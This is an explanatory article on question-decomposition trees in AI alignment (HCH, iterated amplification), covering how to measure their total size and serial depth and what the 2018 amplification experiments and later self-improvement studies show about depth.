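# Serial depth and total size of question-decomposition trees

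## What a decomposition tree is and why its depth matters

Question decomposition is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, giving each to a separate person or copy of an AI model, and combining the answers. Whoever receives a smaller question may split it again, so the questions form a tree with the original at the top. The method interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because it might let people supervise work that is too large for any one of them to check.

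A tenant wants to know which of two flats would cost her less per month. She asks one friend what flat A would cost and another what flat B would cost. Each friend splits the question in two, asking one person about rent and bills and another about the commute. Those four people look up the figures, the two friends add them, and the tenant compares the totals. The four who look up figures don't need to know that anyone is moving house. A *call* is one question put to one person or one copy of a model, together with the answer, so this example has seven calls. A *message* is the text or data that passes from one call to another, and the whole structure is a *decomposition tree*.

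### HCH and the finite trees that stand in for it

Paul Christiano described the idealised version of such a tree in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016). He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if he could use the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought it the best available way to specify precisely a human's "enlightened judgment", and he called it an inaccessible ideal that practical systems could only approximate.

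The definition doesn't require the consulting to stop. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of Hughs, none of whom works on the question. Readers of the essay raised this problem, and one of them, Vaniver, gave the usual remedy, in which Hugh answers whatever he can himself, splits only what is too complicated, and passes along a note of how finely he and his copies have already divided the problem. Christiano agreed with another reader that without some such ordering of the questions, HCH is not uniquely defined for a given human.

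To reason about actual work, people therefore use a finite tree. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research non-profit Ought, describes how to budget one. A worker has 15 minutes for a short task, and the whole system may make at most *n* calls to workers. Each worker who asks a sub-question passes on part of her budget of calls and gets back whatever is unused. HCH is the limiting case in which *n* is unbounded.

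These trees grow quickly. In the thought experiment that opens Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a person has 15 minutes and 100 fast copies of herself to delegate to. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the tree has 10,101 calls. A reader asked Christiano what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, which comes to about 1.1 billion calls. He guessed that getting from no calculus to general relativity was "in the ballpark", but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader was unconvinced, arguing that nobody could become fluent even in calculus in one day.

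Christiano's guess assumes that messages can contain pointers. A pointer is a reference to data that the recipient can pass on unopened or open only in part. Ought observes that without pointers the tree could not sort a list of a million items, because the first worker could not read the list in 15 minutes. Pointers let the tree run any algorithm in principle. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal counterpart for language models: any computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which the context each call must hold can be exponentially smaller than the computation time of the whole.

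These results guarantee that a suitable tree exists, but workers who each see a small piece of the problem would still have to find it. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is the claim that they can split hard questions, level by level, into questions that one short call can answer, and combine the answers into a good answer to the original. Everything that follows assumes this, since a tree's depth matters little if no tree works.

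### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Running a billion model calls for each question is impractical. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method that never runs the large tree. A human expert receives a question and asks the current model several sub-questions, reading each answer before asking the next, then writes an answer to the original question. In this step, called *amplification*, the human and several copies of the model together answer better than one copy alone. In the next step, *distillation*, the developers train the model to produce that same answer directly from the question. The improved model replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats.

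At the start the model answers at random, so the human gets no help from it and the model learns only what she can answer unaided. She can then use its answers to handle questions one split further away, and the model learns those in turn. Each training iteration performs only one level of decomposition and relies on answers the model has already learned for the levels below. If every imitation were perfect, ten iterations with ten sub-questions each would produce a model that answers like the ten-level tree that Christiano discussed with his reader. The tree itself "is discarded as an artifact of training", as Christiano and colleagues put it, and the finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way.

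### Seven calls in three steps or in seven

Three numbers describe a decomposition tree. Its *total size* is the number of calls in it, including the top one, and a question that appears in two branches counts twice. Its *nesting depth* is the number of levels of delegation below the top question. Its *longest chain* is the largest number of calls that must happen one after another because each needs an earlier answer. A call that asks sub-questions counts once in this chain, when it gives its answer. Computer scientists also call the length of this chain the serial depth, the span or the critical path.

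The tenant's tree looks like this, with T for the tenant, A and B for her two friends, and the four people who look up figures at the bottom:

```
              T
           /     \
          A       B
         / \     / \
       A1   A2 B1   B2
```

This tree has a total size of seven and a nesting depth of two. Its longest chain is three, because all four people at the bottom can work at the same time, then both friends, then the tenant. This works because each asker can write both her questions before seeing an answer to either. A *round* is a batch of sub-questions that one call sends out together, and each asker in this tree needs only one round.

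Now suppose the tenant has moved in and the boiler has broken. She asks friend A what is wrong with it. He asks one person to read the error code off the display, then asks another what that code means on that model. Once the tenant hears that the fan has failed, she asks friend B who could replace it. B has to find out which shop stocks the fan before he can ask which fitter could collect it there. The drawing is the same as before, with seven calls and two levels of delegation, but the longest chain is now seven. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so having more people available would not get the boiler repaired any sooner.

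Mixed cases fall in between:

| Who waits for whom | Order in which the calls finish | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Both askers at each level send one round | A1, A2, B1 and B2 together; A and B together; T | 3 |
| A and B run side by side, but each asks its two questions in turn | A1 and B1; A2 and B2; A and B; T | 4 |
| T needs A's answer before asking B, but A and B each send one round | A1 and A2; A; B1 and B2; B; T | 5 |
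| Every question depends on the answer before it | A1; A2; A; B1; B2; B; T | 7 |

So the length of the longest chain can be anywhere from the number of levels, counting the top one, to the total size of the tree. It depends on which answers each asker needed before she could write her next question, which the drawing doesn't show.

Dependencies of this kind are easy to miss in a list of sub-questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes a person who breaks down the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two attacks might interact. The third sub-question needs the answers to the first two as input, so it has to wait for a second round. The longest chain is therefore three calls, even though listing the three sub-questions as siblings, one level below the top, suggests two.

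### What more workers can buy

Total size determines how much labour a tree takes, and serial depth limits how much adding people can speed it up. If the fast copies in Ought's thought experiment were ordinary people who each worked for 15 minutes, the tree of 10,101 calls would take about 2,500 hours of labour. With enough people, the top person would have her answer after 45 minutes if each asker sent all her questions in one round. If every question had to wait for the one before it, the same tree would take 105 days without a break, however many people were available.

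This difference doesn't show up in HCH. As Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on the essay, the definition gives each human a fixed amount of time to think and stops that human's clock while the copies below are working. A chain of a billion calls therefore takes no more of the top human's time than a chain of ten. Ought ran into the problem when it considered real workers, because if sub-calls take real time, the whole tree has to finish within the 15 minutes of the person at the top. Its preferred solution was to stop the clock and have a fresh worker take over after each answer arrives, using the notes her predecessor left. This keeps every contribution short, but the chain still takes as long as before.

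Developers of current systems that delegate to copies of a language model have had to measure depth and total size separately. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the delay before an answer as the sum of running times along the slowest path of dependent calls, and the cost as a sum over all calls, so a designer can reduce one without changing the other. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), on systems for lengthy research tasks, similarly notes that launching more assistants does not help when one branch is much longer than the rest. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 assistants at once. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the company used a count of critical steps to distinguish real parallel progress from padding, though it has not published the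 full algorithm.

In some of these systems, the model also decides during the run which calls must wait for others. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which a model writes code that calls further models on parts of a long text, checks the results, and revises its plan. This lets it recover from a bad first split, but each revision that depends on earlier results lengthens the chain of calls that must run one after another.

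### Layers as the limit on a distilled model

Christiano and colleagues did not regard long chains as an obstacle. They noted that the copies can run one after another, and that tasks which are hard to do in parallel are a problem for human teams but "fine" for their method. This is right within one training iteration, because the model answers quickly enough for the human to wait. Long chains become a problem during distillation, when the model has to give the final answer without the intermediate steps.

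A *forward pass* is one run of a neural network through its fixed stack of layers. In a language model, each pass produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network's *width*, the amount of work it does at once, can be enormous, but each layer has to wait for the one below it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as capable of vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation. A model can get around this limit with *chain of thought*, intermediate text that it writes and then reads back. Each token of that text takes another forward pass, so the model gains serial steps but takes longer.

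The same three researchers use the term *opaque serial depth* for the longest path of computation in a model that does not pass through readable text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that this depth is roughly proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. They find that it has grown only slowly in recent years across models with published weights.

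Training iterations do not add layers to the model. In each iteration, the amplified system makes several forward passes in sequence, with the human's decisions in between, and the model must then reproduce the outcome in a single pass if it writes no chain of thought. Ten iterations could take the model from imitating one person to imitating a billion calls with the same number of layers. A tree whose calls mostly run in parallel is easier to imitate, because developers can add width without adding sequential steps, although width has its own limits. If the calls depend on one another, the model needs a shortcut, a shorter computation that gives the same answer. Christiano and colleagues expected models to find such shortcuts by learning heuristics that treat a problem as a whole. If a question has no shortcut, the model must write out its intermediate steps and take the time they require.

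## How to count the calls and find the longest chain

To judge whether a tree's chain is too long for a deadline, or for a model with a fixed number of layers, we need to measure it. This requires a list of the calls and, for each call, the earlier answers it depended on.

### From a list of calls to a longest path

List every call, including the top one. Then draw an arrow from call X to call Y wherever Y depends on X's answer. Every call depends on the answers to its own sub-questions, so an arrow runs from each sub-question to the call that asked it.

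Rounds add more arrows. If the tenant needs friend A's answer before she can write her question for friend B, then B and the two people B will ask must all wait for A, so arrows run from A to everyone in B's branch. Once all the arrows are drawn, the longest chain is the path along them that passes through the most calls.

A later question needs an arrow from an earlier answer if the asker could not have written the question, word for word, without seeing that answer. It also needs an arrow if she would ask it only when the earlier answer came out a certain way, although she could remove that arrow by asking the question in advance and discarding the answer if she turns out not to need it.

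If some calls take longer than others, give each call its duration and look for the path with the largest total. There is no need to list every path. Go through the calls in an order that respects the arrows, and for each one add its own duration to the latest finishing time among the calls it needs. Here is the search for a flat again, with invented durations and one round per asker:

| Call | Own time (minutes) | Waits for | Finishes at minute |
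|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | nobody | 5 |
| A2 | 20 | nobody | 20 |
| B1 | 10 | nobody | 10 |
| B2 | 10 | nobody | 10 |
| A | 5 | A1, A2 | 25 |
| B | 10 | B1, B2 | 20 |
| T | 5 | A, B | 30 |

The calls take 65 minutes of work in total, but the tenant has her answer after 30. Working backwards from T, we find that the slowest path is A2, A, T. Every path contains three calls, so we can identify the slowest only by comparing durations. If A2 took 10 minutes instead of 20, the tenant would get her answer only five minutes sooner, because she would then be waiting for B.

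*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* uses this kind of weighted path to train a system that decides which model calls to make. The method scores each call by dividing the length of the longest path through it by the length of the longest path overall. Each call's training penalty for slowness is proportional to its score. A2 would score 1 and receive the full penalty, B1 would score 25/30 and receive five-sixths of it, and A1 would score 15/30 and receive half.

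The same paper's measurements show that waiting time depends more on the slowest path than on total cost. On a set of school mathematics problems, one method asked the model the same question several times independently and took the most common answer. Another, GDesigner, passed messages between model calls in a pattern it had learned. Both cost a little under a fifth of a US cent per problem, but the first took about 11 seconds and GDesigner took 32. GDesigner was also more accurate, at 93% against 90%. Across all seven methods compared, the waiting time works out to one second for every 48 to 56 tokens on the slowest path.

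### Formulas for a regular tree

Suppose delegation goes *d* levels deep, and every call above the bottom level sends out *k* rounds of *b* questions each. Let N(*d*) be the total number of calls in this tree and S(*d*) the number of calls in its longest chain. A call at the bottom level sends out no questions, so N(0) and S(0) are both 1.

The top call counts as one, and each of its *kb* questions starts a smaller tree with one level fewer. The total size is therefore

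N(*d*) = 1 + *kb* × N(*d* − 1).

The smaller trees within a round run side by side and take equally long, so a round adds the chain of only one of them. The rounds themselves follow one another, and there are *k* of them:

S(*d*) = 1 + *k* × S(*d* − 1).

The total is *N* = 1 + *kb* + (*kb*)² + … + (*kb*)^*d*, and the longest chain is *S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d*. *S* does not depend on *b*, the number of questions per round.

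Take trees with five levels of delegation in which every asker has ten questions. They differ only in how the askers divide those ten questions into rounds:

| Rounds per asker (*k*) | Questions per round (*b*) | Total size | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 111,111 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 111,111 | 63 |
| 5 | 2 | 111,111 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 1 | 111,111 | 111,111 |

All four trees have the same nesting depth, so nesting depth is a poor guide to serial depth. Adding a level multiplies the size by about ten in every row. The extra level adds one call to the longest chain if everyone sends one round, but makes the chain about five times longer if everyone sends five rounds.

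The chain is 63 whether every asker sends two rounds of five questions or sends nine at once and then a single follow-up that depends on the answers. If only the asker at the top sends a follow-up, the chain is 11. In an irregular tree, the length of any call's chain is one plus the sum of the longest chain lengths from each of its rounds.

The tree of 1.1 billion calls that Christiano discussed with his reader has ten levels including the top, so *d* is 9. If each call takes a day, the tree gives an answer in ten days with one round per asker, 1,023 days (nearly three years) with two, about 6,700 years with five, and three million years with ten. What such a tree could achieve in practice therefore depends partly on how many rounds people would need.

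### Linear HCH

The smallest value of *kb* is 1, which gives linear HCH, where each person may ask one copy one question. Both formulas then give *d* + 1, so every call lies on the longest chain and extra workers don't help.

The calls in linear HCH all run one after another, as do those in the bottom row of the table, but linear HCH nests them much more deeply. A linear chain of 111,111 calls has 111,110 levels of delegation, while the tree in the table has five. Each iteration of amplification and distillation adds one level, so a model could in principle learn to imitate the tree in six iterations but would need 111,111 for the linear chain.

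Some work does fit a linear chain. An example in the comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. A single table of numbers holds everything the next step requires, so a worker can take the table, carry out one step and pass it on.

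Research may be harder to hand on like this. In the same discussion, one participant questioned whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, would fail to match one scientist thinking for a year. A second agreed that they could probably match her, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. The second participant guessed that each newcomer would need a day or two to absorb what the others had found. If so, a year of new thinking would take between 61 and 73 week-long calls instead of 52. A third comment imagined that each scientist spends the entire week catching up before being replaced, in which case no chain is long enough. A count of calls is therefore meaningful only alongside the length of each call and how much of it is spent reading the message.

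### Work, span and a limited number of workers

The longest chain determines the finishing time if a worker is always free to take the next question. With fewer workers, questions queue up, and the finishing time also depends on the tree's total size.

Computer scientists call the total number of steps a parallel program performs its *work*, and the longest chain of steps that depend on one another its *span*. Guy Blelloch built both measures into the parallel programming language NESL in the 1990s, using the word "depth" for span. The total work of two tasks is the sum of their work, whether they run side by side or in turn. Their combined span is the sum of their spans if they run in turn, but only the longer of the two if they run side by side. The formulas for N and S apply these rules, counting each call as one step.

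Dividing work by span gives the average number of workers a tree can keep busy when it finishes as fast as possible. For the trees in the table, that number is about 18,500 with one round per asker, 1,760 with two, 28 with five, and 1 with ten.

Suppose that *p* workers are available and every call takes one step. They can't finish in fewer than N/*p* steps, because somebody has to do all the work, and they can't finish in fewer than S steps either. Richard Brent proved in 1974 that they never need to take much longer than these limits:

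time ≤ (N − S)/*p* + S.

We can prove Brent's bound by sorting the calls into S batches so that each batch needs answers only from earlier batches. A batch of *n* calls takes at most (*n* − 1)/*p* + 1 steps, even if some workers are idle in its last step. The batches contain N calls in total, so adding up these limits over all S batches gives the bound.

With two rounds per asker and 1,000 workers, the bound is 111,048/1,000 + 63, or about 174 steps, but the work can be done in 159. The 100,000 calls at the bottom of this tree come in 32 batches of 3,125, and each batch takes 1,000 workers four steps. The other 31 batches contain at most 625 calls each and take one step each. No schedule for 1,000 workers could take fewer than 112 steps. Adding workers would shorten the time until there were 3,125 of them, when it would reach its minimum of 63 steps.

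With the same 1,000 workers, the bound for one round per asker is 117 steps. Cutting the chain from 63 to 6 therefore saves only about a third of the time, because most of the remaining steps come from the total number of calls. With five rounds per asker, the bound is 4,013 steps, nearly all of which come from the length of the chain.

Sorting the calls into batches requires knowing them in advance, but people in a decomposition tree write their questions as answers come in. The same bound still holds for any schedule in which no worker is idle while a question is ready to answer.

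### Repeated questions

Counting a repeated question every time it appears greatly increases the total number of calls for some problems. The Fibonacci numbers, for example, begin with 0 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. To find the 30th, a call can use one copy to find the 29th and another to find the 28th. The copy working on the 29th also makes a call for the 28th, so that question is counted twice, and questions about smaller numbers repeat too.

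This tree makes 2,692,537 calls to answer 31 distinct questions. If the workers save each answer to a shared list and check it before asking, 31 calls are enough. The longest chain is 30 calls either way, because computing each number from the 2nd to the 30th still requires the one before it.

Work divided by span is about 90,000 for the full tree, so it could keep about that many workers busy, but almost all of them would be repeating someone else's sum. With a shared list, there is barely enough work for one person. A high ratio of size to chain length can therefore mean either that a problem divides well among many people or that they would spend most of their effort on repeated questions. You can tell which by counting the distinct questions separately.

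HCH has no shared list of answers. Each copy of Hugh knows only what his asker sent him, so all 2.7 million calls count. Developers who run an actual tree can store answers, but they have to decide when two questions are the same. Two questions may have the same wording but different attached data. Under Ought's budgeting scheme, the same question might also get a better answer from a worker allowed 500 calls than from one allowed five.

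### Links between branches

In a tree, a call can pass information only to its asker and to the copies it consults. One commenter on Yudkowsky's critique thought this would be a problem for creative scientific and engineering work, and used game-playing programs to illustrate it. If a program examines each line of play separately, short-lived workers can take one line each and report back. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would fit this pattern because it trained its intuition only between games. A better program might refine its intuition during a game, using what it learned from one line of play to judge the next. It would need what the commenter called horizontal links between the branches.

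The reply's writer appears to be Christiano, since they describe the original post on amplification as their own. They argued that a branch doesn't need the link because it can rerun the entire other branch inside itself, so one can "just unroll the computation".

Linking two branches so that one can pass its answer to the other can reduce the total number of calls, but it doesn't shorten the longest chain. Suppose that branch Y can't begin until branch X has finished, and that each branch makes 1,000 calls with a longest chain of 20. With a link, X runs once and passes its answer to Y, which takes 2,000 calls in total. Without one, the person at the top of the tree asks both questions at once and Y runs its own copy of X, which takes 3,000. The chain through both branches is 40 calls in either case, because Y has to wait for X's answer.

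The number of extra calls grows quickly as links are added. If each of ten branches needs the results of all the branches before it, a linked structure runs ten branches. The unrolled tree runs 1,023, because each branch contains copies of all the earlier ones, which in turn contain copies of the branches before them. The longest chain is ten branches long in both structures, because each branch must wait for the one before it. Ten independent branches could run in parallel in the time of one.

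The reply conceded that re-running branches would be uncompetitive for anyone running the tree in full, but noted that iterated amplification never does this. However, the copies also add nesting because the tenth branch contains the ninth, which contains the eighth, and so on. The unrolled tree therefore has at least nine extra levels, which the model needs additional training iterations to learn. The reply accepted that an inefficient tree needs more iterations, but predicted that training speed would depend mostly on how quickly the model can learn anything new.

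Re-running also assumes that a copy gives the same answer each time, but language models often don't. Y could then build on a different answer from X than the one the top person receives. A link or a stored answer would avoid this.

### Counting errors and how to spot them

An asker works before her first round, between rounds and at the end, so an observer may count her as a separate step each time. In a regular tree this gives a chain of 2S − 1 instead of S, so the tenant's search for a flat would have five steps instead of three. Either convention is fine if you also use it for the total size, but comparing the longer chain with a size that counts each asker once makes a tree look more sequential than it is.

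Inferring dependencies from the order of calls in a log can overstate the longest chain. A program that sends its questions one at a time logs them in sequence, whether or not each question needed the earlier answers. Drawing an arrow from each call to the next then produces a single chain containing every call in the tree. A long run of questions that contain nothing from the answers before them is a sign of this mistake.

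Leaving out arrows causes the opposite error. Suppose the tenant needs A's answer before she can ask B, and someone draws this as a single arrow from A to B. The longest path is then A1, A, B, T, which is four calls, but the correct count is five. Writing out the schedule exposes the problem, because it shows B's helpers working before the tenant has asked B anything.

Average durations are also misleading, because a round lasts as long as its slowest call. If nine calls in ten take one minute and the tenth takes ten minutes, the average call takes 1.9 minutes. A round of ten such calls takes 6.9 minutes on average, since about two rounds in three contain at least one slow call. An estimate based on the average call will look accurate for a chain of single questions but far too low for wide rounds.

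Brent's bound assumes that people waiting for answers can do other work. If they have to stay at their desks, 781 of the 1,000 workers in the tree with two rounds per asker can be waiting at once, leaving 219 to answer the questions at the bottom. Each batch of 3,125 then takes 15 steps instead of four. The symptom is a growing queue of questions while everyone seems busy. With only five workers, the tree would never finish, because the line of askers from the top to the second-to-last level would occupy all five.

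## What the first amplification experiments show about depth

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification and distillation on five puzzles small enough for us to count the calls by hand. Their trained model used one pass through nine layers to answer questions whose trees can contain more than a hundred calls. How much we can learn from this about long chains depends on how many of those calls had to be made one after another.

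### Five puzzles and a program in place of the human

Each puzzle gives the model a set of facts and asks questions about them. At the largest size, the puzzles look like this:

| Task | Facts | Question | How the question splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard search | A value for every string of six bits | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern such as `0**1**` add up to? | Put 0 in place of the first wildcard, then 1, and add the two sums |
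| Permutation powering | A permutation, which is a rule that rearranges 64 items | Where does item x end up if the rule is applied *k* times? | Apply the rule half the times, then apply it the other half to the result |
| Sequential assignments | Definitions of 64 variables, each a number or a function of two earlier variables | What is the value of x? | Look up x's definition, evaluate the two variables in it, look up the function's value |
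| Shortest path | A network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, then ask how far it is from there |
| Union find | 64 points joined into eight separate trees, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in x's tree? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask the same question there |

A short program took the human expert's place, choosing the sub-questions and combining the answers. It could also look up single facts, such as where the permutation sends one item, and these lookups were always correct. A second network learned to imitate the program, so the researchers needed to consult the program itself only 6,000 times for sequential assignments, 24,000 times for shortest path, and between those numbers for the other tasks. The main model then learned from the answers that this imitator produced together with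 several copies of the main model.

The puzzles began at size 8 and grew to 64. The size went up by one each time the model matched at least 85% of the amplified system's answers.

The model was a small transformer. Six layers processed all the facts at once, before the model received any question, and three more layers processed the question using the result. A small decoder then produced an answer only one or two symbols long, so almost all of the model's serial computation took place in those nine layers.

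For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of queries to the program.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a hard-coded program avoids the main uncertainty about their method, which is whether people can usefully split real questions. They could also choose a mix of questions that gave the model practice at every level of the tree. In permutation powering, for example, a fifth of the questions were about powers from 32 to 63, a fifth were about powers from 16 to 31, and so on down to squares and cubes. For a realistic task, a designer would have to find a suitable mix without knowing which sub-questions would come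 up.

### Two trees with opposite shapes

In wildcard search, a pattern with six wildcards splits into two patterns with five, each of those into two with four, and so on down to 64 individual strings. If we count each lookup as a call, the tree has 127 calls. The program asks its two questions one after the other, but the second doesn't depend on the answer to the first, so each call needs only one round of questions. The longest chain is seven calls.

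Permutation powering also splits each question in two, but the halves can't run at the same time. To find where x ends up after 32 applications, an asker first asks where it is after 16. If the answer is y, she then asks where y ends up after another 16, a question she can't write until she knows y. Every asker therefore sends two rounds of one question. The tree has six levels, for 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 applications, and its 63 calls form a single chain. The 63rd power, the highest in the task, takes a chain of 94 calls, while applying the permutation one step at a time would take only 63 lookups.

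The chain is this long because each call follows a single item. A call could instead return the whole table for half the power, showing where each of the 64 items ends up. Looking up each entry of the original table in that same table gives the table for two applications, and all 64 lookups can happen at once. Repeating this with each new table gives 4, 8, 16 and then 32 applications, so five squarings are enough for the 32nd power. The 63rd power needs six steps, because each step can at most double the highest power available. The drawback is that each message has to carry 64 items instead of one.

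### Chains in the other three puzzles

The paper gives no chain lengths for the remaining tasks, so the estimates below are calculated from its description of how the puzzles were generated.

In sequential assignments, the first eight variables are plain numbers, and each later variable applies a function to two randomly chosen earlier ones. An asker can evaluate both of those earlier variables in one round, so the length of the chain depends on the longest path from the variable being asked about back to a plain number.

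Mathematicians have studied the same structure as a model of random circuits, in which each new gate takes its inputs from randomly chosen earlier gates. Devroye and Janson conjectured a formula for the length of the longest path back from a gate in *Long and short paths in uniform random recursive dags* (2009), and Broutin and Fawzi proved it in *Longest path distance in random circuits* (2011). With two inputs per gate, the longest path back from the newest of *n* gates approaches 4.31 times the natural logarithm of *n*. A path that follows one random input at each gate is only about as long as the logarithm itself. Waiting for the slower input at every gate therefore makes the chain more than four times as long, but the chain still grows slowly compared with the circuit.

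The puzzle starts with eight numbers instead of one, so the relevant logarithm is that of 64/8, or about 2.1. The formula then gives nine levels for the last variable, which is too high because the formula describes very large circuits. An approximate calculation that adds the 56 later variables one at a time gives about six levels for the last variable and eight or nine for the deepest of all 64. Each level adds three calls to the chain, one to evaluate the expression, one to look up the definition and one to look up the function's value. The last variable therefore has a chain of about 20 calls, in a tree that averages 68 calls.

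In the shortest-path puzzle, each point has two outgoing links on average, so the number of points within reach roughly doubles with each step and reaches about 64 after six steps. *Typical distances in the directed configuration model* (van der Hoorn and Olvera-Cravioto, 2015) proved that in large random networks of this kind, the typical distance between two points is close to the base-2 logarithm of the number of points, as long as a route exists. Some pairs are further apart, but *The diameter of the directed configuration model* (2020) shows that the longest distance also grows in proportion to this logarithm.

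For two points six links apart, the program's procedure for measuring distance has a chain of 22 calls, including its tests of whether two points are neighbours. This count assumes that a single call can find the first point on the path between them, which is the hard part. To find that point, the program asks the model the same question again, compares the answer with either a random neighbour or another answer from the model, and keeps the better one. Because the question repeats, the tree never reaches a bottom level. The procedure works during training because the model always has a current guess, which the comparisons gradually improve.

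A finite tree for the same question would follow every outgoing link for six steps. If each point had exactly two links, the tree would have 127 calls and a chain of seven, as in wildcard search. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares the program's method to a recursion of this kind from dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a problem from answers to smaller versions of it.

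In union find, an unlabelled point is on average about five links from its label, and about one in eleven is more than ten links away. If each call moves one link closer to the label, the answer depends on about five successive moves. The program may also choose a point further along the path, which would take fewer moves but make each choice harder. The paper doesn't give the full procedure, so we can't count the calls exactly.

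Growing the puzzles from 8 to 64 lengthened these chains at most moderately, so the eightfold increase in size is a much weaker test of depth than it sounds. The typical distance in the shortest-path puzzle goes from about three links to six, and in union find from about two to five. The chains don't grow at all in wildcard search, where the size parameter controls how many strings have non-zero values but not the number of wildcards, or in permutation powering, where it controls how many items the rule rearranges but not the highest power.

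### How errors build up from level to level

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for each recursion depth, from squares and cubes up to powers between 32 and 63. Accuracy fell in two steps from each depth to the next. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was at the depth below, because it needed several correct answers from that model. The model was then less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate.

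Small error rates at each level can compound. Suppose the model makes its own mistake on 1% of the questions at each level, mistakes are independent, and every answer needs two correct answers from the level below. The model then gets 99% of squares right, 97% of fourth powers, 93% of eighth powers, 86% of sixteenth powers and 73% of thirty-second powers. The last figure is also the probability that all 31 calls in the tree that are not lookups succeed, if each fails 1% of the time. A distilled model can answer without waiting for the whole tree to run, but errors still accumulate as they would across the tree.

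Accuracy can be low even when the chain is short. The tree for six wildcards has a chain only seven calls long, but it contains 63 calls that are not lookups, so on the same assumptions the model would get only 53% of those questions right. Under these simple assumptions, accuracy depends on how many answers have to be right, regardless of whether they are produced in parallel or in sequence.

Errors mattered less in the actual training because, as the model improved on small powers, the amplified system gave it better answers to learn from on larger powers. The program could also return a question mark when sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, which kept some mistakes from causing wrong answers at higher levels. Lookups stayed correct at every size, so the lowest level always started from reliable facts.

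### Why nine layers were enough

Each training answer took only three to ten calls to the model and about as many to the imitator of the program. The calls could run one after another because, as Christiano and colleagues write, the copies "don't need to run in parallel". The model's nine layers had to cover the rest of the chain of 63.

The table method suggests how they could have done so. In each of the first six layers, attention lets the record for one item draw on the records for others. In principle, a layer could perform one squaring for all 64 items at once, and the task needs five or six squarings. Attention can also pool many facts at once, which helps in adding up the values in wildcard search. The paper doesn't report which methods the network learned, so this is only a plausible explanation of why the tasks fit.

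We know the tasks fit within the network's nine layers because the comparison model learned them from correct answers. If a task had needed more sequential steps than nine layers could provide, that model should have struggled too. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a model can learn from its own amplified answers, but a poor test of depth. A better test of depth would keep the network fixed and lengthen the chain until training on correct answers failed.

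A model could also pass the 85% threshold while failing on the longest chains. By the approximate calculation above, about one variable in six has more than six levels of dependency at full size. A model that got only those variables wrong would fall just short of the threshold, but one that failed only beyond seven levels would pass easily. The permutation powering results are more informative about the longest chains because the researchers plotted that task's deepest questions separately.

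Evans and colleagues pointed out that an exponentially large tree of calls cannot in general be distilled into a single call, so the method can fail no matter which model the developers choose. They gave AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, as an example of partial success. It distils a huge search through possible moves into a network that plays chess and Go very well but not perfectly, and it plays even better when it can search during the game.

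### Later experiments with longer ladders

Evans and colleagues knew of no other published implementation in 2019. They noted that the 2018 experiment trained a new model for each puzzle, and that each puzzle split only into smaller versions of itself. They proposed training a single model on many kinds of decomposition, using school mathematics or the steps of computer programs. They also proposed a model that answers directly when it is confident and otherwise splits the question and calls itself several times. Such a model could use extra passes on a chain that is too long for one pass.

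A later experiment with language models went through more levels. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, used correct examples to teach a model with 582 million parameters to add numbers of up to six digits. After that, the model produced its own training data. It wrote out a step that shortened a sum by one digit, then answered the shorter sum directly. The researchers trained it to answer the original sum without the written step, then moved on to sums one digit longer. After 22 rounds of self-improvement, the model could add 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy.

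Removing one digit at a time creates a linear chain, because each shorter sum comes from the one before it. Zhang and Parkes found that mistakes in such a process usually multiply within a few rounds, which they called "error avalanching". Unlike the 2018 model, theirs had no source of reliable facts beyond six digits. To compensate, they had the model shorten each sum several times, guess the full answer after each step, and take a majority vote. They also posed equivalent versions of a question and discarded the answers if they disagreed too often.

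These checks must have been effective. If losses simply compounded over 22 rounds, the model would have to lose less than 0.1% of its accuracy per round to end at 98%. Accumulated errors still eventually ended the training.

*LADDER* (2025) avoids this problem by checking answers. Its model writes progressively easier versions of a hard problem, practises on them, and works back up. This raised a three-billion-parameter model's score on undergraduate integration problems from 1% to 82%. However, the model does not combine its answers to the easier versions into a solution, so the result has little bearing on how long a chain a model can absorb.

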